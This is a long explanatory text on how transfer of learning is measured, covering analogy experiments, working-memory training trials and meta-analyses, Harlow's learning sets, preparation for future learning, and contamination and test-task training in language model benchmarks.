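In round numbers, reading the story raises the solution rate from 10% to 30%, so an estimated 20% of people used the story without prompting. The hint raises the rate from 30% to 75%, so another 45% could apply the story once they knew it was relevant. The remaining 25% didn't find the solution even with the hint. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus conclude that most people had stored the story but failed to access it. Pedone (2001) notes that noticing the connection was also a major obstacle when people had studied a diagram instead of a story. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), most studies of this kind have found that people do better with a hint.

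If the fourth experiment had included only the group without a hint, the 20% result would have suggested that most students had forgotten the story or couldn't apply it. The 92% result from the group with the hint, taken alone, would have suggested that students readily carry ideas from one subject to another.

The effect of the hint is clear even with such small groups. The 95% intervals run from about 65% to 99% with the hint and from 7% to 45% without it. The evidence for unprompted use is weaker. Three solutions from 15 people is a higher rate than four from 50, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The fifth experiment has a better comparison, because it separates out people who had failed to solve the problem before reading a story. Of the 18 who then read about the fortress, seven solved it afterwards without a hint. None of the nine who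 read about the twins did. Chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 4% of the time.

The control group also makes it unlikely that people improved after the hint just because they had another attempt. One of its ten members solved the problem at the first attempt, before reading any story. The other nine had the same extra attempts and the same hint to use their story as everyone else, but none of them solved it.

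But the hint also revealed that a connection existed, and with only three stories to consider, people could try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak point out that this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in a person's memory might be useful. The hinted score therefore estimates what people can do after someone has narrowed the search for them.

### Lasers and ultrasound

The same design can show which kinds of similarity help people notice an analogy and which help them apply it. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, gave students a story about a broken light bulb, which scientists repair by pointing several weak beams at the filament from different directions. About 16 students read each of the four versions. The beams were either lasers, which are much like X-rays, or ultrasound. The scientists used weak beams either because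 a strong one would break the glass, as a strong ray would destroy healthy tissue, or because none of their machines could produce a strong one.

| Version of the story | Solved the radiation problem before the hint | Solved it by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

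Replacing the laser with ultrasound cut the average rate before the hint from 51% to 26%, but barely changed the final rate, which went from 68% to 64%. The type of beam affected whether people thought of the story, but made little difference to whether they could use it. Changing the reason for the weak beams lowered both rates, from 54% to 23% before the hint and from 78% to 54% by the end. Without the final rates, the two changes would have looked about equally harmful.

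### Comparing two stories

In a follow-up paper, *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to help people notice the connection themselves. Some people read the fortress story and another in which a fire chief has neighbours surround a burning shed and throw their buckets of water all at once. These readers then described how the two stories were alike. Others read one of these stories and an unrelated one. The people with two relevant stories found the solution more often, both before the hint and by the end, and those whose descriptions captured the shared principle did best. Gick and Holyoak proposed that comparing the stories leads people to form a schema, a general description of this type of problem that leaves out details such as the soldiers and the buckets.

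Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit came from comparing the stories or just from reading an extra one. Nineteen students read and compared two relevant stories, and another 19 read the same stories without comparing them. Before the hint, 47% of the first group and 16% of the second solved the problem. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74%. Students who hadn't compared the stories could apply them just as well, but were much less likely to think of doing so. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples as the best-established way to encourage this kind of transfer.

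FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1983 work and classes it as successful. That attempt, a student project, repeated an experiment in which everyone compared two stories and half also read a sentence stating the principle. In the original, 62% of people who read the principle solved the problem before the hint, compared with 40% of those who didn't read it. In the replication, with 175 people recruited online, the figures were 39% and 14%. The principle helped about as much as before, but 14% is close to what people usually achieve with no story, so the replication gives little support to the idea that comparing two stories is enough. However, the replication had no group without stories, and its online participants may have read the stories less carefully.

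### Changing the setting

In most of these experiments, the problem came within minutes of the stories, in the same room and from the same person. Participants could have guessed that the two were connected, even if nobody said so. Holyoak and Koh acknowledge that this guess might explain all of the 20 points that seemed to show spontaneous use in the 1980 and 1983 experiments. (It can't easily explain the advantage of reading two relevant stories over one, because both groups had the same reason to be suspicious.)

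Spencer and Weisberg tested the effect of the setting in 1986. Some students received the stories and the problem from the same experimenter, while others received the stories from an experimenter and the problem from their course instructor, as a class demonstration. Catrambone and Holyoak report that when the setting changed, very few people solved the problem without a hint. They caution that most of the students had described the stories' common principle poorly, so the result didn't show how students with a better schema might have done.

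Catrambone and Holyoak then ran a similar test with 97 students. After reading two stories, everyone spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Some then tried the radiation problem, and the others tried it a week later in a different room. Before the hint, about 11% solved it after half an hour and 6% after a week, no better than people who have read no story. After the hint, the totals rose to 65% and 42%. Many students still had the knowledge they needed, but half an hour of unrelated work was enough to stop them using it. This suggests that the change of setting hurt their performance more than the passing of time did.

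An experiment that teaches and tests in one session therefore supports a claim about people who have some reason to connect the lesson with the test. To conclude that they would use the lesson elsewhere, we have to assume that the setting gave them no clue, which was probably false with these stories. Adding a group with a hint doesn't solve the problem, because any clue from the setting still raises the score of the group without a hint.

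A change of setting doesn't always prevent transfer. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and tried to solve a problem about repairing a light bulb with lasers, with no hint that the two problems were connected. Of these students, 81% found the solution, compared with 10% of ten students whose textbooks didn't cover the radiation problem. The researchers hadn't assigned the textbooks at random, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to differences between classes. The students probably succeeded because lasers are so similar to X-rays, and a sealed bulb is so similar to a body with a tumour inside.

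More thorough teaching may also help. In another experiment by Catrambone and Holyoak, 23 students studied three examples, answered detailed questions about what the examples had in common, and tried a version of the radiation problem that mentioned rays arriving "all at once". A week later, 74% solved it without a hint. The experiment combined several changes and had no group without examples, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Ross and Ormerod (2024), in *Using instruction checks to measure source understanding in analogical transfer*, question whether transfer that takes so much preparation should be called spontaneous.

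### Analogies outside the laboratory

Scientists have compared atoms to planetary systems and the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Goldwater (2021) points out that such distant analogies are common in history, but that people in laboratory studies rarely think of one even when it would help them.

The two kinds of evidence measure different things. A historian starts with analogies that somebody drew and can count how many were distant, whereas an experimenter starts with people who have learned something useful and measures how many of them use it. Suppose a scientist meets 1,000 problems that she could solve with an idea from another field, and notices the connection in 50 of them. Her notebooks will record those 50 analogies but not the 950 she missed. A historian could reasonably say that she often drew distant analogies, while an experimenter could reasonably say that she usually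 failed to.

Scientists also differ from the students in these experiments. Holyoak and Koh cite physics research showing that beginners classify problems by surface features and experts by the principles involved, which should make it easier for experts to recall a case with the right structure. Scientists may also work on a problem for months before they come across the idea that solves it. In the 1980 paper, trying the problem before reading the story made no difference, but the first attempt lasted only ten minutes. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people problems they failed to solve and later showed them analogous cues. Even people who had not been told of a connection used the cues, so the low rates from the story-first design may not apply when the problem comes first.

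Transfer can still fail between puzzles that are almost identical. Ross and Ormerod asked 120 people to arrange 12 playing cards in a grid so that every row and column in use had exactly one king, one queen and one jack. The solution requires gaps between the cards, and one version of the puzzle supplied blank cards to fill them. Of the people who started with the ordinary version, 30% solved it, compared with 35% of those who had already tried the version with blanks, which was not a detectable difference. But only 36% of this second group had solved the version with blanks, so most had no solution to transfer. Practice seemed to help more in the other order, with 57% solving the version with blanks after trying the ordinary one.

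Because Gick and Holyoak assigned people at random to receive the hint or not, their results support a causal claim about the hint's effect on American students given the fortress story and the radiation problem. They warned against generalising much further from one problem and a handful of stories. Testing thousands more students with the same materials would not remove that limit, just as more images from one hospital do not show how a program will perform at another. To estimate how often people transfer what they know in ordinary life, researchers would need a sample of the occasions when people could have done so, including those nobody noticed.

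Results on the same problem may change over time. Ross and Ormerod avoided the radiation problem because many participants have already seen it and more people now understand how radiotherapy works. Anyone who repeats the 1980 experiments today needs a new control group, since the old rate of 8% without a story may no longer be right.

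## Memory training, and transfer that shows only in later learning

The fortress story gave its readers one idea that solved one later problem. Schools and training companies often hope for broader transfer, in which exercising a mental ability on one task strengthens it for many others. Teachers once defended Latin as training for the mind in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested for such transfer at the start of the twentieth century.

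### Shared elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Once these people had become much faster, the researchers tested them on marking other kinds of words. In the first paper of the same series, Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) trained six people and concluded that improving one mental function need not improve similar ones, and may even harm them. Practice on one task improved another only where the two had "identical elements".

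On this account, learning to write letters helps a child write words because words contain letters. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits until he could recall far more than the usual seven or so. His skill did not carry over to strings of letters, where he could still recall only about seven.

Thorndike and Woodworth compared each person's scores before and after training without a control group, so the usual improvement on a repeated test would have looked like transfer. They found little transfer despite this bias, which strengthens their conclusion. A bigger weakness is that "element" has no precise meaning. If practice on one task helps with another, someone can nearly always find an element the tasks share, so the theory makes a prediction only when the researcher names the elements beforehand.

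### A claim about intelligence

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind for a short time while using it. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. People who score well on one tend to score well on the other, and the two share about half their variance. If a larger working memory makes people better at reasoning, then training it should raise their fluid intelligence. But because the other half of the variance is not shared, memory could easily improve without affecting reasoning.

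In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues reported that the training raised fluid intelligence. Their participants practised the dual n-back task for about 25 minutes a day. Every three seconds they heard a letter and saw a square somewhere on a screen, and had to say whether either matched the one *n* steps earlier. If someone did well on a block of trials, *n* went up by one for the next block, and if they did badly it went down, so the task stayed hard.

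Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and each had a control group that only took the tests. Nearly everyone took a matrix test, which involves working out which shape completes a pattern, before and after training. The trained groups improved more than the controls, and the groups that trained longer gained more. The psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote that fluid intelligence was "trainable to a significant and meaningful degree", and several companies sold versions of the task.

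Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, looked at the four groups separately.

| Training sessions | Matrix test | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, 18 items | No |
| 12 | Bochumer Matrizen-Test, 29 items in 10 minutes | No |
| 17 | Bochumer Matrizen-Test, 29 items in 10 minutes | Yes |
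| 19 | Bochumer Matrizen-Test, 29 items in 20 minutes | Yes |

Some of these groups had only seven or eight people. The trained and control groups started with similar scores and finished with well-separated ones only in the 17-session study. The apparent effect of longer training is also hard to interpret, because the 8-day group took a different test from the rest, and the 19-day group had twice as long to complete the test as the 12-day and 17-day groups.

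Jaeggi and colleagues ran a larger study in 2010, with 25 people on the dual task and 43 untreated controls. The trained group gained 0.98 standard deviations on Raven's test, and the controls gained 0.10. On the Bochumer test the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, and the difference could have been due to chance.

### Trials with two control groups

Redick and colleagues used both an untreated control group and an active one, to account for repeated testing, effort and expectations. Twenty-four people did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 did 20 sessions of a visual search task that also got harder as they improved, and 20 did no training. All three groups took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, memory, knowledge and speed before, during and after the training period.

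The two trained groups became much better at their own tasks, but neither improved more than the untreated group on any of the 17 tests. Other teams got similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, people who did 20 sessions of dual n-back kept their skill at it for at least six months, but had no advantage over people who had practised tracking objects or done nothing on any untrained measure. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* describes a six-week online trial that had both kinds of control group and also found no transfer to reasoning, or even to other tests of working memory.

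How much can one such trial rule out? In Redick and colleagues' data, the average correlation between a person's scores on the same test at different times was 0.53. With 24 people in one group and 20 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference between their gains on one test is roughly

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{2(1-0.53)\left(\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{20}\right)} \approx \pm\, 0.58 \text{ standard deviations}$$

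The trial would probably have detected a true advantage as large as the 0.88 found on Raven's test in 2010, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2. Detecting an advantage of 0.2 reliably would take more than 300 people in each group. Averaging several tests narrows the interval, but not enough to settle whether there is a small effect. Redick and colleagues state that their trial had excellent power to detect medium and large effects, but most of the later argument is about small ones.

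### Three other reasons for a higher score

People who have trained for a month may expect to improve, and so try harder on the final test than people who have done nothing. Redick and colleagues didn't tell participants that the study was about training, but ten of the 23 dual n-back trainees who answered a survey still said that it had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 others. One trainee reported remembering orders better at work. The tests showed no improvement, so trainees' own reports are poor evidence that the training worked.

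Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues found evidence in 2016 that expectation might also affect scores. They recruited students with two advertisements, one of which included a claim that brain training could raise intelligence. Everyone then did the same hour of training. Those who had answered the advertisement with this claim improved on reasoning tests by the equivalent of five to ten IQ points, and the others did not. But the students chose which advertisement to answer, so the groups may have differed in more than their expectations.

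**Practice on similar tests.** In the six-week online trial, all the groups improved by similar amounts when they retook several of the tests. Any control group allows for gains from retaking a test, but the training can also be practice for the test. The dual n-back task involves remembering positions on a grid under time pressure, and a matrix test involves comparing shapes on a grid, often under time pressure. Someone could get better at the matrix test through these shared elements without reasoning any better about anything else. An untreated group gets no such practice, and an active control group gets it only if its task has the same features.

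**A single outcome test.** No reasoning test measures only reasoning. A simple way to write the gain on test *j* is

$$\text{gain}_j = \lambda_j \times (\text{gain in the ability}) + (\text{gain specific to test } j)$$

where λ, the loading, measures how closely the test is tied to the ability. With one test, a researcher can't separate the two terms. With several, a real gain in the ability should appear on all of them, and be largest where the loading is highest. In Redick and colleagues' data, Raven's advanced test had a loading of 0.67 on general intelligence and a speed test, comparing rows of numbers, had 0.16. If training raised general intelligence by half a standard deviation, scores should rise by about 0.34 on the first test and 0.08 on the second.

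Scores on separate tests can change by very different amounts even when the underlying ability hasn't changed. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* followed people through far more training than earlier trials had provided. On tests of acquired knowledge, the changes in the trained group ranged from a loss of 0.33 standard deviations to a gain of 0.21. The factor underlying these tests changed by −0.10, which was within the range expected by chance. A study that used only the test with the largest gain would have reported a benefit.

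Researchers who use many tests and pick out the successes can also mistake chance for a real effect. With 17 independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Redick and colleagues therefore required significance at the 1% level for each test.

### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis combines many studies by putting their results on a common scale, here the difference between the two groups' gains divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, an effect of 0.20 equals three points.

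Melby-Lervåg and Hulme (2013), in *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, combined 23 studies of different training programmes. The effect was 0.79 on verbal working-memory tasks and 0.52 on visual and spatial ones. On nonverbal ability it averaged 0.19, but it was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with untreated controls and 0.00 in the ten with active controls. The working-memory figures are probably too high, because in three cases the analysis counted the trained task itself as a transfer task.

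Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme extended the work to 87 studies in 2016. These are their results for n-back training alone:

| Outcome | Untreated controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal working-memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Visual and spatial working-memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Nonverbal reasoning (far transfer) | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The trials with active controls that found the largest effects on reasoning all had fewer than 20 people per group. In most of them, the control group did worse on the second test than on the first, which is unusual and makes the trained group look better. Melby-Lervåg and her colleagues recommended that researchers stop running trials with untreated controls and that journals stop publishing them.

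Other pooled results show how narrow near transfer can be. Across 33 randomised trials of n-back training, with 203 effects, the benefit was medium-sized on untrained versions of the n-back task. It was very small, and about the same size, on other working-memory tasks, reasoning and mental control. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, trained people on tasks that alternate between remembering and another activity. The trainees improved on similar tasks with different materials but not on fluid intelligence. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected both results. If n-back practice mostly improves n-back, it is doubtful that the training enlarges working memory, which is the first step in the argument that it raises intelligence.

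### What the defenders reply

In 2015, Jacky Au, Jaeggi and others published their own meta-analysis of 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults. They found an effect of 0.24 on fluid intelligence, or between three and four IQ points. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme reanalysed the data, adjusting for differences between the groups before training and keeping only nonverbal tests, and got 0.13, or about two points. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, so by then the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a small average gain reflected better reasoning.

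Au and colleagues also disputed the explanation based on expectation. If expectation raises scores, active control groups should improve more than untreated ones. They found that the two kinds of control group improved about equally, and that for some reason the *trained* groups had done better in the studies with untreated controls. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme replied that the control groups did differ, though not significantly, and that 12 studies of each kind were too few to rule out a difference. Au and colleagues then compared the two kinds of control group within trials that had used both, where everything else was the same, and again found no difference.

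This is the best of the defenders' arguments, because it removes differences between laboratories. It still assumes that the active control task raised people's expectations as much as memory training did, and a control task can fail to do that even when people work just as hard at it. In Redick and colleagues' survey, the visual search group put in as much effort as the n-back group and enjoyed the task about as much, but they were less likely to think their memory or intelligence had improved.

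The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* describes a third analysis of the same data, by Michael Dougherty, Toby Hamovitz and Joe Tidwell. They used Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for no effect as well as for an effect. They, too, found evidence for transfer in the studies with untreated controls but not in those with active controls.

Another reply is that training helps only those who improve at the trained task. In 2011 Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall effect on fluid intelligence in children, but when they split the trained children by how much they had improved at n-back, the half that improved more had also gained more on the reasoning tests than the other half and the controls. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reports another trial in children, in which the same split showed no such difference.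 The split is weak evidence anyway, because children who improve most at a difficult game may also be the most motivated or the quickest to learn, and might gain more on any test they take twice. Comparing them with the whole control group loses the benefit of random assignment.

Pergher and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the many differences between trials, such as length of training, type of task, place and supervision. The 33 randomised trials showed no sign that age, the amount of training or the choice of single or dual n-back made a difference, which counts against the 2008 claim that more training produces more intelligence. Some untried combination might still work better.

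Newer results have not strengthened the original claim. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects in cognition* (2022) compares training that grows harder with the same training at a fixed, easy level. Both groups use the same materials, but those in the easy group can more easily guess that they are the controls. Even so, the harder training gave no advantage on other tasks. *Cogmed cognitive training for working memory* (2025), a review of trials of a commercial programme, still calls the benefits of such training debated. Results published in 2026 cover 175 people who took a five-day programme. Those whose working memory improved more also tended to read slightly better, but only among the younger adults, and this link does not show that the training caused the better reading.

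Together, the trials are good evidence that people improve at the trained task and at closely related tasks. They are consistent with an average gain in reasoning of at most a few IQ points, and the gain has tended to be smaller in trials with better control groups.

### Nine dimensions of distance

All these meta-analyses treat the step from n-back to a matrix test as far transfer. Barnett and Ceci argue that transfer can be "far" in nine ways. Three concern the content of what someone transfers, and six concern the context. The last column shows where the memory studies fall on each.

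| Dimension | What it describes | From dual n-back to a matrix test |
|---|---|---|
| *Content* | | |
| Learned skill | How specific or general the learning is | Supporters hope for a general capacity, but it may be a trick for one task |
| Performance change | Whether speed, accuracy or approach improves | More puzzles solved, often within a time limit |
| Memory demands | Whether the person must recall what to use, or only carry it out | None, if a larger capacity works automatically |
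| *Context* | | |
| Knowledge domain | How different the subjects are | Letters and squares, then abstract patterns |
| Physical context | Whether the place changes | Usually the same laboratory or computer |
| Temporal context | How much time passes | Usually days |
| Functional context | Whether the purpose changes, as from school to play | Both are tasks for a research study |
| Social context | Whether the person works alone or with others | Alone both times |
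| Modality | Whether the form changes, as from hearing to writing | Sounds and positions, then printed patterns |

If memory training does what its supporters hope, the transfer in these studies is far in content but near on most dimensions of context. Even a large effect on matrix tests would not show whether people reason better at work a year later, when nobody is testing them. The fortress story differs from the memory studies because its readers had to recall a specific solution, which a person with better memory capacity would not need to do.

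If we divide each dimension into just "near" and "far", there are 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations, and researchers have tried only a few. This is why Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Suppose that the true effect is 0.40 when only the subject changes and zero when the place and purpose change too. A reviewer who finds eight studies of the first kind and two of the second will report an average of 0.32. With two of the first and eight of the second, the average is 0.08. The difference between these figures reflects which studies researchers chose to run, and neither figure applies to any particular case. (The same problem arose when averages over shifted test sets hid opposite trends in their parts.)

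The objection has less force against the memory meta-analyses, which mostly combine studies with similar training, tests and settings. Their averages are reasonable estimates for that combination. The problem arises when people cite these averages as evidence that far transfer of every kind is rare, or when a company cites a positive average as evidence that its game will help at school.

### Monkeys that learned to learn

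So far, the measure of transfer has been how well people do when they first meet the new task. But earlier learning might help a person learn the new task faster even if she does no better at first. This is usually called learning to learn, and Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, traces its modern study to a 1949 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow.

Harlow showed a monkey two objects that differed in colour, shape or size, with food under one of them. The monkey chose between them for several trials, and the food was always under the same object. Harlow then started a new problem with two new objects, and continued this way for 344 problems. As Medin (1972) points out, the monkeys could never get better at the first trial of a problem, which only supplied information, because nothing about two unfamiliar objects shows which one hides the food.

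On the early problems the monkeys learned slowly, over many trials. By the end they were right on the second trial well over 90% of the time. They had learned a rule that applied to any pair of objects: if the first choice is right, repeat it, and if it is wrong, switch. Harlow called this a learning set. If a monkey uses the rule on a share *q* of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy on the second trial is

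$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

so a monkey that is right 95% of the time is using the rule on about 90% of problems. A researcher who had tested transfer only by the first choice would have found 50% at the beginning, 50% after 344 problems, and no sign of learning.

This still supports only a limited claim. Every problem had the same form, with two objects and one hidden reward, so the monkeys may have learned nothing that would help them with a different kind of problem. They had also spent many hours with the apparatus and had probably become calmer and more attentive. A control group that spent the same hours on only a few problems would help separate the effects of variety and familiarity.

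### A lesson hidden in the test

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* applies a similar argument to schools. Some researchers conclude that transfer is very rare and others that it is everywhere, and the tests they use may be part of the reason. In most tests, students cannot use books, consult colleagues, or try something and revise it. These tests measure "transferring out", the direct use of old knowledge on a new problem, but miss "transferring in", the use of old knowledge to understand something new.

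Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford had already found signs of transfer that shows only in later learning. In their study, students who analysed and graphed data from psychology experiments learned more from a later lecture than students who had summarised a chapter about the same experiments, and were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. But the two groups had started from different materials, and nobody knew how they would have compared on a test without the lecture.

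Schwartz and Taylor Martin designed an experiment in 2004 that included both kinds of test. High school students worked on how to compare scores from different distributions. Suppose one student gets 85 on a biology exam with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and another gets 80 on a music exam with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 4. The usual method is to calculate

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

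which gives 1 for the first student and 2 for the second, so the second did better relative to the class. Some of the students had to invent their own way of making such comparisons. The researchers did not expect them to find the correct one. Others, with the same data, learned a graphical version of the standard method from the teacher and practised it.

Later, everyone took a test that contained a difficult problem of this type. In half of the copies, an earlier page included a worked example that showed how to calculate a standardised score. Nobody told the students that the example would help with the later problem. The approximate shares who solved that problem were:

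| | Test without the worked example | Test with the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had tried to invent a method | 30% | 60% |
| Students who had learned and practised a method | 30% | 30% |

A researcher who gave only the ordinary test would have concluded that the two lessons were equally good. One who gave only the test with the example would have found a large difference, but could not have said whether the inventors already knew more or were better able to learn from the example. With all four groups, the answer comes from subtracting one improvement from the other:

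$$(60 - 30) - (30 - 30) = 30 \text{ points}$$

Schwartz and his colleagues call the inventors' advantage "preparation for future learning". The design is known as "double transfer" because a student has to carry something from the lesson into the worked example, then carry the method from the example to the final problem. The second step resembles the no-hint version of the fortress experiments, except that the useful material was on the same test.

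Another possible explanation is that students who already had a method saw no reason to study a second one and skipped over the example. They would then have learned less from it even if they were able to understand it just as well. Requiring everyone to explain the example before continuing would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the difference disappeared, the inventors' advantage would have come mostly from paying more attention to the example, though noticing when a new method is worth reading may still help a student outside the classroom.

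Inventing a solution first does not always prepare students best. TIE, a newspaper for international schools, describes later studies in which students who began with worked solutions generally learned more from the teaching that followed than students who began by inventing. The researchers suggest that trying to invent a solution increases students' motivation and their awareness of what they don't know, while a worked solution gives them better-organised basic knowledge. The double-transfer design is therefore better established than the case for any one way of teaching. It can show that a lesson has an effect that an ordinary test misses, but researchers have to find out separately which lessons have that effect.

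### Few examples and further training

Machine learning researchers measure something similar when they give a trained model a small amount of new data. They either put some solved examples in the model's input, which is called few-shot testing, or fine-tune the model, which updates its weights.

To call this transfer, researchers also need to know how a model without the earlier training would do if given the same examples. Lake and Baroni's invented-word experiment compared networks that had practised on other small languages with one that had not. Like Harlow's monkeys, the practised networks had become better at learning one kind of problem.

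Some parts of the experiment are easier with a model than with students. Researchers can copy a model and give the worked examples to only one of the copies. A student who has seen a worked example can't take the test again as though she hadn't, so Schwartz and Martin had to compare groups of different people and rely on the groups being alike.

Other parts have no close equivalent. A few-shot prompt presents its examples as examples of the task, so the model gets something like the hint in the fortress experiments, while the statistics students had to notice for themselves that an earlier page was useful. With fine-tuning, the speed of learning also depends on choices the researcher makes, such as the learning rate. Slow learning may come from poor settings, so a fair comparison has to tune them equally well for the models with and without earlier training.

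The number of examples a learner needs also doesn't show what it had learned before seeing them. Harlow knew every problem his monkeys had seen in the experiment, and he could be sure that each new problem used a pair of objects they hadn't seen before. A language model that needs only five examples may have worked out an unfamiliar task, or it may have seen the task thousands of times in training and used the examples only to recognise which task the researcher wanted.

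## Language models whose training data cannot be inspected

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading language models can check what text those models were trained on. Developers take the text from much of the internet and rarely publish the collection, which is usually so large that even they can struggle to tell whether it contains something close to a given question. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, staff of the competition website Kaggle report that every major language model they had tried had detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

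### Leaked items and a missing population

A held-out test requires the model to be independent of the test items. Contamination breaks this condition, and the score doesn't reveal by how much. Suppose that a model would get a share *a* of new questions right, that a share *c* of the test items leaked into its training data, and that it gets every leaked item right. Its score is then

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

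If a model answers every leaked item correctly, a score of 90% could come from a true accuracy of 90% with no items leaked, 80% with half leaked, or 50% with four fifths leaked. A larger test with the same share of leaked items would not rule out any of these. Leakage raises the score by *c*(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of items leaked and *a* is the model's true accuracy, so the same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one. If half the items leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would gain 25 points and one with 96% would gain two.

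Calling a test "out-of-distribution" is also hard to justify for these models. The researchers who tested tumour detectors at a fifth hospital knew which three hospitals the training data came from. But nobody outside the company that developed one of these language models can sample its training population. A set of questions about Icelandic property law might be unlike anything in that population, or might come from a website that the developer collected in full.

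The Kaggle staff go further and say that, with so many possible texts, comparing the two distributions is arguably meaningless. They would replace the i.i.d. standard with novelty, so that no test item is too similar to anything the model has seen. This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a model can think for itself, but somebody has to decide what counts as too similar. Items chosen for being unusual are also not a random sample of the questions users ask, so a score on them doesn't estimate how often the model will answer those questions correctly.

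### Copies, paraphrases and practice

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of them asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 624. A model could have met this problem in training in three ways:

- **An exact copy.** The model may have learned that this text is followed by 624. A correct answer is then no evidence that it can multiply.
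- **A paraphrase.** The man has become a woman and the letters have become reports, but the answer is still 624. A search for matching text will miss it.
- **Practice.** The model has worked through thousands of other problems about weekly rates and yearly totals. It still has to solve this one, but a model without the practice would find it harder.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) summarises evidence for all but the last of these. Researchers have found test data from popular benchmarks in training sets, shown that paraphrased items get past string-matching filters, and traced leaks through new datasets built from old benchmarks.

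Careful developers now look for more than exact copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, which makes about five million pairs. It checks for shared passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning in different words. A check like this covers only the data that a team adds itself. If the team starts from a model that somebody else trained, the data used in that earlier training remains unknown.

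### Training on the test task

Most people would call it cheating to train on test items, but practice on the same type of task is ordinary good preparation. It can still mislead anyone who compares two models, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, demonstrate. They took 56 models that had not yet had any final tuning for conversation, and divided them by whether training took place before or after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as mixing questions and answers into the main training text. For each benchmark they fitted

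$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the computation used in training, and *c_e* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 19.1 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

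To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests.

Two further experiments support their explanation. They took older models only and gave some copies the practice, which created a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the untouched copies. Giving everyone the practice then removed it. They also changed the format of the questions while keeping the content. In the usual MMLU format the model sees four answers and picks a letter. In the other format it never sees the list, and the researchers check which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. The table shows the newer models' lead in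 percentage points. (ARC here is a set of school-level questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles in the next section.)

| Benchmark | Answers not listed | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

If newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats. They led only when the questions were multiple choice, so most of their advantage on MMLU came from skill at that format. The trainees who practised on grids and then took a matrix test may have improved in a similar way.

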